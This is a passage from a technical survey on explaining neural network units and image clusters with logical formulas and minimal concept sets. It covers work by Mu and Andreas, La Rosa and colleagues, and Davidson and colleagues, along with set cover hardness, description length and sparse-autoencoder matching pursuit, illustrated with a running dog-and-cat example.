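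The 88 meaningful units were of three kinds. In 50 of them the words in the formula clearly belong together, for example because they all concern bathrooms or towers. Another 10 detect a narrower version of a labelled concept, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". In the remaining 28, the images have something in common that the words don't convey. One of these formulas is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which looks like a jumble until one sees that the images all contain vertical rails. Broden has no label for vertical rails. (*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) lets users name such missing concepts and generates masks for them.)

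The formula alone made sense for only 60 of the 128 units, or 47%. The count of polysemantic units depends on how well people spot a shared pattern and how readily they see one that isn't there.

Mu and Andreas also take the formulas as evidence that units are more specialised than Network Dissection suggests. When each unit is labelled with a single concept, 15 units are labelled "pool table" and 12 "house", and only 42% of the labels belong to just one unit. With three concepts, 97% of the formulas are unique, and with ten, all of them are. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with billions of formulas available, two units that respond to almost the same things will rarely get identical ones. For example, three units in the layer have the formula "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and two have "sink OR toilet OR countertop". These count as different formulas, but all five units seem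 to respond to much the same kind of room.

Some formulas passed a harder test, predicting how a network would classify an altered image. One unit that contributes strongly to the classification "swimming hole" fires for water that isn't blue. When Mu and Andreas made the water in a picture blue, the network classified it as "grotto" instead, and so did several networks with other architectures. A unit that contributes to "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the classification from "corridor" to "clean room". The igloo edit worked only on the network they had studied. These examples were selected, so they show that a formula can be useful, but not how often. Mu and Andreas warn against treating a formula as proof that a unit causes a decision, or the lack of one as proof that the network doesn't represent a concept.

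A unit with a high score doesn't necessarily help the network do its task. The image classifier was somewhat more accurate on images where well-described units fired (a correlation of 0.31). But a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another was less accurate when such units fired (a correlation of −0.60). Its most easily described units relied on crude shortcuts, such as predicting a contradiction whenever the second sentence contained "nobody".

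### Describing more than the strongest activations

All these formulas describe the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, extended the method to the rest. They divided all non-zero activations of one unit into five groups with k-means and searched for a three-concept formula for each group. They call these groups "clusters", but this section calls them ranges, because each covers a range of the unit's activation values, such as 0.8 to 1.5, and "cluster" means a group of images everywhere else here.

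Five ranges require five searches per unit, and an ordinary beam search took more than an hour for one. La Rosa and colleagues cut this to under two minutes by first estimating the highest IoU each formula could have. Their search computed the exact IoU of 129 formulas per unit on average, down from 39,656.

The table gives their averages for the last layer of a ResNet18 trained on Places365. The last column is for DenseNet161, another network trained on the same task. "Default labels" are explained below.

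| Range | IoU | Coverage | Specificity | Default labels, ResNet18 | Default labels, DenseNet161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 93% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 37% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0% | 5% |

The lowest activations have by far the best IoU, but their formulas appear to be meaningless. Most are unions of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recur across many units. La Rosa and colleagues suspected that the units weren't recognising colours, so they ran the search on untrained networks, where it gave every activation range labels of this kind. These are the default labels, which the search returns when activations are random.

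Large sets overlap a lot by chance, which explains the high scores. If a range covered 34% of all pixels and an unrelated label covered 54%, their expected IoU would be about 0.26, almost the same as the 0.27 in the table.

The default labels seem to depend on how close an activation is to zero. The ResNet18 layer ends in a ReLU, so its values near zero are in the lowest range. The DenseNet161 layer has no ReLU and can have negative values, so its values near zero are in the middle, where the default labels also appear.

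Above the lowest activation ranges, La Rosa and colleagues found a pattern they call progressive specialisation. Weaker activations correspond to general things such as buildings and sky, and stronger ones to particular objects. Unit 455, for example, responds to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. The weaker activations often form a ring around the particular object. Part of this ring may be an artefact, because enlarging a coarse activation map by interpolation puts intermediate values around every peak.

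Other units have unrelated labels in different ranges. Unit 368 is labelled windmill in one range, closet in another and amusement park in a third. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand and called a unit polysemantic unless the labels of all its ranges were related. About 85% were polysemantic, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found when looking only at the highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues stress that such judgements are subjective. Much of the increase could also come from their stricter criterion. If each of five ranges independently had a 31% chance of mixing unrelated concepts, 84% of units would have at least one such range.

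La Rosa and colleagues tested whether the network uses the weaker activations by masking the activations in one range at a time and counting how often the predicted class changed. It changed in 9.7% of cases for the lowest range and between 11.6% and 13.8% for the others, so the middle ranges matter. Masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed it in 12.9% of cases, about as often as masking a whole range, so a single strong activation matters far more than a single weak one.

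They also found that looser thresholds produce more colour labels and fewer object labels, as Zhou and colleagues had. They argue that concept size can't explain this, because colours and objects have masks of similar average size. But the ceiling on IoU depends on a concept's total area in the dataset, and a typical colour appears in far more images than a typical object. Their better argument is that when they divided the activations into ranges with equal shares, the top and bottom ranges got different kinds of labels, which suggests that activation strength itself affects the labels.

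*Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) gives a practical reason to examine activations that are not extreme. In a network's output neurons, they helped to find mislabelled images and to pick training examples that made the model less reliant on misleading shortcuts.

### Finding the best formula with certainty

Beam search can miss the best formula. "(Table OR chair) AND dining room" is the best three-concept description of unit 56 in a ResNet18, but tables and chairs are so common that "table OR chair" probably scores badly by itself. If it isn't among the best candidates at length two, the search drops it and never adds "dining room".

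La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, first posted in November 2025, describe a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU. It relies on separating pixels that have exactly one label from pixels that have several. They call these unique and common elements. For a formula that covers I_u unique and I_c common pixels inside the firing, and E_u unique and E_c common pixels outside it,

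IoU = (I_u + I_c) / (|U| + E_u + E_c),

where |U| is the size of the unit's firing. This is the ordinary IoU, written so that the predictable parts stand apart. Two concepts can't share a unique pixel, so the search knows exactly what OR, AND and AND NOT do to the unique counts without looking at the masks again. For common pixels, it can work out only a minimum and a maximum.

This saves work in the running example. If the vocabulary leaves out "animal", the labels are "dog", "cat", "rabbit" and "sofa". "Sofa" then has 5 unique and 35 common images in the cluster, and 350 unique and 10 common images outside it. If the search extends "sofa" with OR or AND NOT, the 350 unique images outside the cluster always remain, because OR never removes an image and AND NOT removes only images that have a second label. Even a formula that covered the whole cluster would therefore have an IoU of at most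 100/450, or 0.22. "Dog" alone reaches 0.50, so the search can discard all these formulas without scoring them. AND can remove unique images, so formulas that use it need separate bounds.

The full procedure is a best-first search.

1. Count the unique and common pixels for every concept, inside and outside the firing.
2. For each concept, calculate an upper and a lower bound on the IoU of the formulas that could grow from it.
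3. Discard every candidate whose upper bound is below the best lower bound found so far.
4. Take the candidate with the highest upper bound. If its bounds come from totals for the whole dataset, refine them with counts for each image and put it back in the list.
5. Otherwise, extend it with more concepts, or compute its exact IoU if it is complete. Use the exact counts to correct the bounds of similar candidates.
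6. Continue until no candidates remain.

The upper bounds are never too low, so the search can't discard the best formula. "Best" here means best for one threshold and one probe dataset, among formulas of up to three different concepts added one at a time. The search excludes a formula such as "(dog AND sofa) OR (cat AND chair)", both because it has four concepts and because it joins two finished pairs.

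La Rosa and Gilpin timed the method on 50 units of a ResNet18. They used three sets of labels, and only Broden's overlap.

| Labels | Concepts | Optimal search | Ordinary beam search | Beam search with the new estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 25 | 0.08 s | 2.8 s | 0.17 s |
| ADE20K, extended | 847 | 91 s | 450 s | 12 s |
| Broden | 1,198 | 5,768 s | 5,929 s | 123 s |

On Broden, the optimal search takes about an hour and a half per unit, roughly as long as an ordinary beam search. It takes longer for units that no formula describes well, because many candidates then have similar bounds.

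With the optimal formulas available, La Rosa and Gilpin could check how often beam search had missed them on Broden.

| | ResNet18 | AlexNet | DenseNet161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam-search results that were not optimal | 9% | 23% | 39% |
| Mean IoU of those results | 0.073 | 0.046 | 0.039 |
| Mean IoU of the optimal formulas | 0.077 | 0.049 | 0.041 |

The two rows of IoUs cover only the units for which the searches disagreed. Spread over all units, the gain in ResNet18 is about 0.0004, which is negligible next to the 0.04 that Mu and Andreas gained by going from one concept to ten. Beam search is therefore good enough for reporting average scores. (La Rosa and Gilpin kept five candidates at each step, so a wider beam might miss even less.)

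When beam search and the optimal search disagreed, their formulas used different concepts in most cases. For unit 56, beam search found "(table AND dining room) OR lamp", which has an IoU of 0.045, while the optimal formula has an IoU of 0.051. A reader would take the beam search formula to describe a unit that mixes two things, and the optimal formula to describe dining furniture.

### Equal scores with different meanings

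Two formulas can apply to the same pixels and still suggest different things about a unit. No image in the running example shows a dog and a cat together, so "dog AND NOT cat" applies to the same 80 images as "dog" and has the same IoU of 0.50. The longer formula seems to mean that a cat would stop the unit from responding to a dog, but there is no image to test this with.

La Rosa and Gilpin found cases in which beam search had produced a formula with an exclusion that the images could not support. One was "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests a unit that responds to ball pits unless they are in dining rooms. The dataset contains flowers in dining rooms but no ball pits in them, so the optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU but applies the exclusion only to flowers. Pairs like this made up 17% of the disagreements between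 the two searches in ResNet18, 2% in AlexNet and 27% in DenseNet161.

Unit 91 in ResNet18 is a similar case. Beam search gives "(pasture OR tent) AND NOT sky" and the optimal search gives "(pasture AND NOT sky) OR tent", both with an IoU of 0.0611. "Pasture" is a scene label that covers the whole picture, so excluding the sky leaves the ground and whatever stands on it. A tent's mask probably contains no sky, so excluding sky from it should change little. Both formulas describe pixels, so "NOT sky" doesn't mean that the unit prefers pictures without a sky.

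Formulas can also get equal scores from different images. If one concept applied to exactly 50 of the cluster's 100 images and another to exactly the other 50, both would have an IoU of 0.50 but share no images. Real units typically have low scores, so many different formulas could match them equally well. For unit 41, beam search found "butcher's shop OR rubble OR meat", with an IoU of 0.0687. The optimal formula is "(pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop", with 0.0691. The guarantee applies to the second formula, but a difference of 0.0004 is no reason to believe that the unit represents pink mountains instead of meat, and slightly different probe images could reverse the order.

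La Rosa and Gilpin acknowledge that quite different formulas can have similar or even identical scores, and they suggest returning every formula within a set distance of the best. That would show people the ambiguity, but they would have several formulas to read for each unit.

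## The smallest set of concepts that explains a cluster

Mu and Andreas stopped at ten concepts and La Rosa and Gilpin at three, and both pairs chose their limit before looking at any unit. Another approach is to look for the shortest list of concepts that still describes a cluster well enough. Much of this work comes from research on clustering in general, so some of the examples below involve Twitter accounts or films instead of images.

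The simplest lists join their concepts with OR. The extension of a list S, written E(S), then contains every image to which at least one of its concepts applies. For the list "dog" OR "cat" in the running example, E(S) has 120 images, 90 of them in the cluster, so coverage is 0.90 and specificity is 0.75.

### Three definitions

There are three common ways to trade the length of the list against its fit:

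1. Set a minimum coverage and a minimum specificity, and find the list with the fewest concepts that meets both. This is the minimal concept set.
2. Set a budget of k concepts, and find the list of at most k concepts with the best score.
3. Set a price λ per concept, and find the list that maximises score(S) − λ·|S|, where |S| is the number of concepts.

Under the first definition, the answer for the running example depends heavily on the levels.

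| Coverage required | Specificity required | Smallest set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | none | {animal} |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | {dog, cat} |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | {dog, cat, rabbit} |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | none |

Coverage alone selects "animal", which is far too broad. The specificity requirement rules it out and makes the list longer. The last row has no solution because only "sofa" applies to the five images without an animal, and nine in ten sofa images are outside the cluster.

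When the number of concepts is capped and IoU is the score, the best list is {dog} for one concept (0.50), {dog, cat} for two (0.69) and {dog, cat, rabbit} for three (0.70). Adding a fourth concept lowers the score. If each concept instead subtracts a fixed penalty from the score, {dog, cat} is best for penalties between about 0.011 and 0.19. Below that range, {dog, cat, rabbit} is best. Above it, {dog} is best until the penalty reaches 0.50, at which point no concept raises the score by more than its penalty.

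Only the first definition can show that the vocabulary contains no adequate description of the cluster, because the other two always return a list, even a bad one.

### Smallest, or just without a spare member

People also call a set minimal when no smaller set inside it meets the requirements, which is a weaker property than being the smallest set. If the only requirement is a coverage of 0.90, {dog, cat} is minimal in this sense, because "dog" alone covers 0.60 of the cluster and "cat" alone covers 0.30. But it isn't the smallest set, since {animal} meets the requirement with one concept.

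When only coverage counts, you can check for unnecessary concepts by removing them one at a time. If every single removal breaks the requirement, so does every larger one, because removing more concepts can't raise coverage. This check fails once specificity counts too. Suppose the vocabulary also had "basket" and "cushion". Each applies to three of the ten cluster images that show neither a dog nor a cat, and the two sets of three don't overlap. Outside the cluster, both apply to the same ten images, none of which shows a dog or a cat.

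| Set | Images in cluster | Images in extension | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| {dog, cat} | 90 | 120 | 0.750 |
| {dog, cat, basket} | 93 | 133 | 0.699 |
| {dog, cat, cushion} | 93 | 133 | 0.699 |
| {dog, cat, basket, cushion} | 96 | 136 | 0.706 |

The set "dog", "cat", "basket" and "cushion" passes when the required levels are 0.90 for coverage and 0.70 for specificity. Removing "dog" or "cat" drops coverage well below 0.90, and removing "basket" or "cushion" drops specificity just below 0.70. But removing both "basket" and "cushion" leaves "dog" and "cat", which pass easily. A program that tries one removal at a time would therefore report four concepts when two are enough.

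### Describing several clusters at once

Davidson, Gourru and Ravi (2018), in *The Cluster Description Problem*, wanted short descriptions of all the clusters in a dataset that would also tell the clusters apart. They start with a finished clustering and a set of labels, which they call tags, that the clustering algorithm never used. Each cluster gets its own list of tags, subject to two conditions:

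- Every item in a cluster has at least one tag from that cluster's list.
- No tag appears in the lists of two clusters.

Among all solutions, they look for the one with the fewest tags in total.

The second condition makes it hard to find any solution at all. With two clusters, each tag can go in the first list or the second, much as a statement can be true or false. If an image in the first cluster has the tags "dog", "sofa" and "lamp", at least one of them must go in the first list, and if an image in the second cluster has the same tags, at least one must go in the second. Deciding whether any assignment meets all such requirements is a form of satisfiability. Davidson and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete even with two clusters and at most three tags per item. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would therefore imply that P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions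 can be checked in polynomial time could also be solved in polynomial time. With two clusters and at most two tags per item, the problem becomes easy.

Often no solution exists. In the running example, five of the cluster's images are labelled only "sofa", so "sofa" must be in the cluster's list. If another cluster also contains an image labelled only "sofa", the two conditions cannot both be met.

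Davidson and colleagues split 1,000 politically active Twitter accounts from the 2016 US primaries into two communities by who retweeted whom, then tried to describe the communities with 136 political hashtags, but no solution existed. When they let the program ignore up to five accounts per community, a variant they call "cover-or-forget", it found a solution after ignoring three, all in the Democratic community. But that community's list contained both "MakeAmericaGreatAgain" and "NeverTrump". They got more consistent lists by adding rules about which hashtags had to appear in the same list and which could not, based on which hashtags people used together.

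With a smaller vocabulary, the program has to leave out more items. For about 5,000 accounts in 32 communities, it left out 123 when it could use all 136 hashtags and 783 when it could use only 25.

Sambaturu, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Algorithms for Generating Provably Near-Optimal Cluster Descriptors for Explainability*, noticed that leaving some items unexplained can favour one cluster over another. They tested this on two clusters of Flickr photographs, grouped by links such as a shared location rather than by a vision model. When they maximised total coverage, three tags covered almost 90% of one cluster but only 57% of the other. They therefore set a separate coverage requirement for each cluster.

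They also prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can meet every requirement and guarantee a number of tags within any fixed multiple of the minimum. Under certain conditions, their own algorithm almost always reaches at least an eighth of the required coverage with at most twice the minimum number of tags. A requirement of 90% would therefore guarantee only about 11% coverage. In their experiments with two clusters, however, the algorithm reached at least 80% of the best possible coverage. As they raised the requirement, the number of tags grew slowly at first, then steeply. The last few items in a cluster, like the five sofas, tend to need more extra tags than the rest.

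### Disjoint lists can still be too broad

Keeping the lists separate doesn't make them specific. If "animal" goes on the list for the cluster in the running example, no other list may include it, but the word's specificity stays at 0.16.

Liu, Tyagin and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Practical Explainability with Cluster Descriptors*, point out that minimising the number of tags even favours such words, because a few very common tags can cover most items. They add a penalty to the number of tags. For each cluster it is proportional to

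(Σ n_j)²,

where n_j is the number of items in the whole dataset with tag j, and the sum runs over the tags in the cluster's list. In the running example, {animal} gives 600² and {dog, cat} gives (80 + 40)², so "animal" gets 25 times the penalty.

Penalizing common tags would favour the right choice here, but the penalty depends on how common a tag is, not on whether its images are in the cluster. If a cluster consisted of exactly the 600 animal images, "animal" would describe it perfectly but get the same penalty. Requiring a minimum specificity avoids this problem.

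### Lists joined by AND

Downey and Ravi (2025), in *Disjunctive and Conjunctive Normal Form Explanations of Clusters Using Auxiliary Information*, tried describing a cluster with two lists of tags, where every item must have at least one tag from each list, as in "(baby OR dog) AND (car OR house)". They find a short list that covers the cluster, remove its tags from the data, and then find a second list that also covers the cluster.

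An image with only one tag can't satisfy both lists, so the method must first drop the five sofa images from the running example. The first list is then {animal}, and the second could be {dog, cat, rabbit}. 130 images satisfy both lists, which raises the specificity from 0.16 to 0.73. This improvement is partly luck, because the method also chooses the second list for its coverage, without using any images outside the cluster.

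Downey and Ravi's results with single lists show that the smallest list of tags covering a cluster can be uninformative. For a cluster of 25,518 people from the 1994 US census, the smallest list was {female, male}. For a cluster of college majors, the two tags were an earnings premium below the median and one above it. Both lists cover everything, so neither shows what distinguishes its cluster. Downey and Ravi fixed this by keeping only the more common tag of each opposite pair, after which the college majors needed three tags instead of two.

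In another test, they described one cluster of films with two tags, above-median revenue and above-median budget. They summarise the cluster as high-budget films with significant revenue, but the tags are joined by OR, so a film needs only one of them to match. When they excluded tags that were common in both this cluster and another, the list grew from two tags to seven, including below-median budget. As in the running example, the first list was short partly because it didn't have to distinguish the cluster from anything else.

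### Set cover and greedy selection

Finding the shortest list of concepts that covers every image in one cluster is the set cover problem, in which the goal is to choose the fewest sets from a collection that together contain every item. (Downey and Ravi use an equivalent version called hitting set.) The obvious method is greedy. It first picks the concept that covers the most images, then repeatedly picks the one that covers the most remaining images until all are covered.

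Greedy selection can choose more concepts than necessary. Suppose a cluster has 12 images. Concept A covers six of them and concept B covers the other six, so two concepts suffice. Concept C covers four of A's images and three of B's. Greedy selection picks C first because it covers the most images, then needs both A and B to cover the rest, for a total of three concepts.

| Step | New images from A | New images from B | New images from C | Choice |
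|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 7 | C |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | – | B |
| 3 | 2 | – | – | A |

The greedy method ends up with all three concepts. C looks best at the start but becomes redundant once A and B are in the list.

There is a limit to how badly this can go. Suppose some k concepts cover all n images. At every step, those k concepts between them cover whatever is still uncovered, so at least one of them covers a k-th of it or more. The greedy choice is at least as good. After t steps, the number of uncovered images is therefore at most

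n·(1 − 1/k)^t.

If k concepts can cover all n images in a cluster, the first k concepts that greedy selection picks cover at least 63% of them, because less than 1/e (about 37%) remain uncovered. If the best k concepts cover only part of the cluster, the same argument guarantees that greedy selection covers at least 63% as many images as they do. When k concepts do cover the whole cluster, greedy selection also covers it within k·ln n steps, rounded up, because less than one image would remain. For a cluster of 100 images, ln n is about 4.6, so if two concepts suffice, greedy selection needs at most ten.

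This is close to the best guarantee that any fast method can offer. *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* (2013) proves that it is NP-hard to get within a factor of (1 − ε)·ln n of the smallest cover, for any ε above zero. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can do so in every case. Earlier results needed stronger assumptions. One from 1998, described in *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results* (2021), ruled out factors below a quarter of log n, assuming that some problems in NP take more than about n^(log log n) steps.

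Checking which assumption a hardness result uses has become more important since October 2026, when AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard form of satisfiability, takes exponential time. Hundreds of studies relied on it, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n). That is faster than exponential time but far slower than any fixed power of n, so P versus NP remains open and the 2013 result still stands.

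The hardness concerns the worst case as the problem grows. In practice, someone who wants a list short enough to read can often find the true minimum. A vocabulary of 1,200 concepts has about 287 million sets of three, few enough for a computer to score them all. It has about 20 trillion sets of five, which calls for smarter methods such as integer programming.

### Why the guarantees don't carry over to IoU

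The greedy guarantee depends on two properties of coverage that IoU lacks. Adding a concept never lowers coverage, and the gain from adding a given concept never increases as the list grows. The second property is called submodularity.

Adding "sofa" to {dog, cat, rabbit} cuts the IoU from 0.70 to 0.21, so the first property fails. The second fails too. Adding "basket" to {dog, cat} lowers the IoU from 0.692 to 0.664, but adding it to {dog, cat, cushion} raises the IoU from 0.664 to 0.686. This is because "basket" and "cushion" share ten images outside the cluster, which "cushion" has already brought in.

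A greedy search that stops when the IoU no longer rises can end far from the best list. Suppose ten concepts each cover a different ten images of a cluster of 100, and all ten also apply to the same 100 images outside it. Together they have an IoU of 100/200, or 0.50. An eleventh concept applies to one image from each group of ten and to nothing else. The search picks this concept first because its IoU is 10/100, or 0.10, while each of the others has an IoU of 10/200, or 0.05. Adding any of the others then lowers the IoU to 19/200, or 0.095, so the search stops at 0.10.

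The eleventh concept has an IoU of 0.10 and each of the others has 0.05, so the greedy search takes the eleventh first. Adding any other concept lowers the IoU to 19/200, or 0.095, so the search stops at 0.10, a fifth of the best possible IoU. With more and larger groups, that fraction can get arbitrarily close to zero. For example, with 100 groups of 100 images, and as many images outside the cluster as in it, the search would stop at 0.01 instead of reaching 0.50. La Rosa and Gilpin's search guarantees the best IoU by using upper bounds to rule out formulas, rather than by choosing greedily.

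Discarding every concept with low specificity and then choosing greedily for coverage can still produce a list with low specificity if the remaining concepts overlap. Suppose two concepts apply to the same 70 images in the cluster, and each also applies to a different set of 30 images outside it, with no overlap between the two sets. Each concept has a specificity of 0.70, but together they have a specificity of only 70/130, or 0.54. The method works if the remaining concepts have no images in common, because the specificity of the list is then a weighted average of theirs.

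### Letting description length set the size

All three definitions leave a number for the researcher to choose: a required level, a limit or a penalty. Description length offers a way to derive the penalty. It considers a message that identifies exactly which images are in the cluster, sent to someone who has the dataset and all its labels. The message can first name some concepts and then correct the errors in the list of images they define. The best set of concepts makes the whole message shortest.

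With V concepts in the vocabulary, naming one takes log₂V bits. The correction has two parts. One marks which images in the extension really belong to the cluster, and the other marks which images outside the extension belong to it too. If m is the number of concepts, N the number of images in the dataset, U the cluster, E the extension and h the number of images in both U and E, the total is about

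m·log₂V + |E|·H(h/|E|) + (N − |E|)·H((|U| − h)/(N − |E|)),

where H(p) = −p·log₂p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p). (This leaves out the few bits needed to state the counts.) The table gives the cost for the running example with a vocabulary of 1,200 concepts, each figure rounded separately.

| Concepts | Bits to name them | Bits to list the cluster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 808 | 808 |
| Dog | 10 | 441 | 451 |
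| Animal | 10 | 440 | 450 |
| Dog, cat | 20 | 211 | 232 |
| Dog, cat, rabbit | 31 | 171 | 202 |
| Dog, cat, rabbit, sofa | 41 | 356 | 397 |

The shortest message names "dog", "cat" and "rabbit". Naming "rabbit" takes 10 bits but makes the message shorter overall. Without it, the message has to identify ten cluster images among the 9,880 that show neither a dog nor a cat, which takes about 11 bits per image. "Rabbit" reduces those ten to five. Adding "sofa" would cover the remaining five, but the message would then have to separate 100 cluster images from 385 others.

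The number of bits by which a list shortens the description, before counting the bits needed to name its concepts, equals the mutual information between the list and the cluster multiplied by the number of images. For "dog" that is 0.037 bits × 10,000, or about 367 bits. Choosing the shortest message is therefore a case of the third definition, with total mutual information as the score and log₂V as the penalty for each concept. Description length penalises broad concepts as little as mutual information does, so "dog" and "animal" score almost the same.

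The result depends much more on which concepts the vocabulary contains than on how many. If it included "pet", that one concept would replace three and shorten the message to 181 bits. "Rabbit" saves 40 bits, not counting the bits needed to name it, so it would be worth including until the vocabulary had about a trillion concepts.

The number of images matters more. Suppose the dataset had only 2,000 images in the same proportions, so that a cluster of 20 had 12 dogs, six cats, one rabbit and one sofa without an animal. Including "rabbit" would then save only 8 bits and add 10, so the best list would be {dog, cat}. Description length replaces an arbitrary penalty for each concept with a calculated one, but the size of the best list still depends on how many images the researcher used.

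### Minimal sets behind a prediction

A short list of concepts can also explain a network's prediction. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, look for sets of concepts that are enough to keep a prediction unchanged. This differs from describing a cluster because it tests the effect of changing the representation instead of comparing sets of images.

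Each concept is represented as a direction in the network's representation space. These directions come from CLIP's text encoder, so the method needs no labelled images. Erasing a concept means removing the image vector's component along that direction. A set of concepts is sufficient if the network still gives the same answer after everything else in the vocabulary is erased. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set with no smaller sufficient set inside it. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the answer, with no smaller set inside it that also does so.

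Strictly, a set of concepts is sufficient only if the answer stays the same whichever of the other concepts are erased. The number of combinations to check doubles with each concept added to the vocabulary. Canizales and colleagues avoid checking them all by assuming that if the original answer is reproduced with some concepts erased, restoring any of those concepts won't change it. Each set then needs only one test, with all the other concepts erased. They report evidence that the assumption is reasonable.

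An image can have a great many abductive explanations, because the only limit on their size is that they contain no unnecessary concepts. The table gives the average number per image that three searches found with one of the erasure methods. The first search runs for a limited number of steps. The second tests each explanation found by the first on all the other images. The third tries every set of one or two concepts.

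| Network and images | Limited search | Shared across images | All sets of up to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, cars it recognised | 43 | 548 | 216 |
| ResNet18, trucks it misclassified | 29 | 88 | 614 |
| VGG19, cats it recognised | 63 | 714 | 167 |
| VGG19, lakes it took for pasture | 195 | 10,234 | 4 |

None of the searches is complete, so the true numbers are probably higher. For a ship, the single concept "harbour" could be enough, but other minimal sets make little sense. For CLIP, one of the most widely applicable explanations of correctly classified ships was "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea" together, and "fairy" alone was enough for many satellite images of crops. A minimal set can be one of thousands, and the definition does not favour the sensible ones.

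To make the results readable, Canizales and colleagues choose the K explanations that together apply to the most images. This is the maximum coverage problem, which they solve greedily. In all four reported groups of images, at least one erasure method covered every image with at most five explanations, and the next-best methods needed at most ten. When they pooled images with different predictions, individual explanations applied to a much smaller share, which suggests that they don't fit just any image.

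Explanations with one or two concepts applied to more images than longer ones, and Canizales and colleagues conclude that searching for longer ones is unnecessary. Their method may exaggerate the difference, because one of their three searches tried every set of up to two concepts on every image, while longer sets turned up only in the limited search and in the attempts to reuse its results. They could easily have missed a long explanation that applied to many images.

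## When one concept is spread over several units

Researchers can also start from a concept, such as "dog", and ask how many units it takes to pick out its images. This treats the units as a classifier. Precision is the share of the units' firing that occurs on images of the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's images on which the units fire.

### Early evidence from combined channels

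In 2018, Fong and Vedaldi learned a weight for every channel in a layer for each Broden concept, then predicted the concept's mask from the weighted sum of the channels' activation maps. For most concepts, the combination matched the mask better than the best single channel did, and many channels contributed to several concepts. The rotation test had shown that single channels match more concepts than random directions do, but it had not shown that one channel is enough for a concept.

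In *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) introduced FALCON, which describes units with words from image captions. In the networks they studied, they could explain less than 20% of the representation space using single units, and more using groups of units. The 20% figure depends on what FALCON accepts as an explanation.

A weighted sum can act as OR or AND, depending on the cut-off. If two units each have a weight of 1, a cut-off of 0.5 means that either unit is enough (OR), and a cut-off of 1.5 means that both must fire (AND). But a sum over 256 channels is hard to read, so later methods search for small groups of units and join them with OR or AND alone.

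### Feature splitting

Although sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were meant to give each concept its own latent, a large SAE often has several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single broad latent. This is called feature splitting. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes it as a broad set of inputs that is roughly the union of several narrow sets with little overlap. Training favours small overlaps because it penalises activating many latents for the same input.

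A single concept can be split over hundreds of units. In one test on a language model, Zhang and colleagues took an SAE with 4,000 latents and collected the words and word fragments on which its latent for a given first letter fired. In an SAE with 65,000 latents, a median of 579 latents fired mainly within that set, and together they covered only 75% of it.

### Matching pursuit: joining latents with OR

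When a concept is split over several units, the obvious remedy is to join them with OR. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) does this with a greedy search called Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, which counts a latent as firing on an image whenever its value is above zero.

1. Take all images that show the concept as the target.
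2. Find the latent whose firing best matches the target, using F-beta with β no higher than 1, which favours precision.
3. Add this latent to the group. The group fires on an image if any of its latents does.
4. Compare the group with all the concept's images. If F1 hasn't risen, drop the new latent and stop.
5. Otherwise, remove the images on which the new latent fires from the target and return to step 2, until the group reaches its maximum size.

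(The printed formula for the final score joins the latents with AND, but the algorithm uses OR.)

The running example shows why precision matters so much in step 2. The dataset has 80 dogs. Suppose one latent fires on the 100 images in the cluster, another on 38 long-haired dogs (28 of them in the cluster) and a third on 36 short-haired dogs (26 in the cluster).

| Latent | Images | Dogs | F1 | F0.5 |
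|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster | 100 | 60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Long-haired dogs | 38 | 38 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Short-haired dogs | 36 | 36 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

With β = 1, the search starts with the cluster latent. Adding the other two covers every remaining dog, but F1 gets no higher than 0.80 because OR can't remove the cluster's 40 images without dogs. With β = 0.5, the search picks the long-haired dogs and then the short-haired ones, reaching an F1 of 0.96. It stops there because the cluster latent would add the last six dogs along with the same 40 images without dogs.

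Klotz and colleagues saw the same pattern. With a β of 1, the first latent gave a good score, but adding more soon stopped improving it. Lower values needed more latents but reached higher scores. They chose a β of 0.5 and a maximum of three latents, beyond which scores levelled off. When they allowed up to 20 latents on a set of 312 bird attributes, half of the attributes used five or fewer, and very few used more than ten.

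The search also has to account for what the group already covers. Simply joining the latents with the best individual scores worked badly. For one SAE with 256 latents, ten latents chosen that way scored 0.08, compared with 0.34 for matching pursuit. (Both figures include the correction for chance described next.)

### The untrained SAE as a baseline

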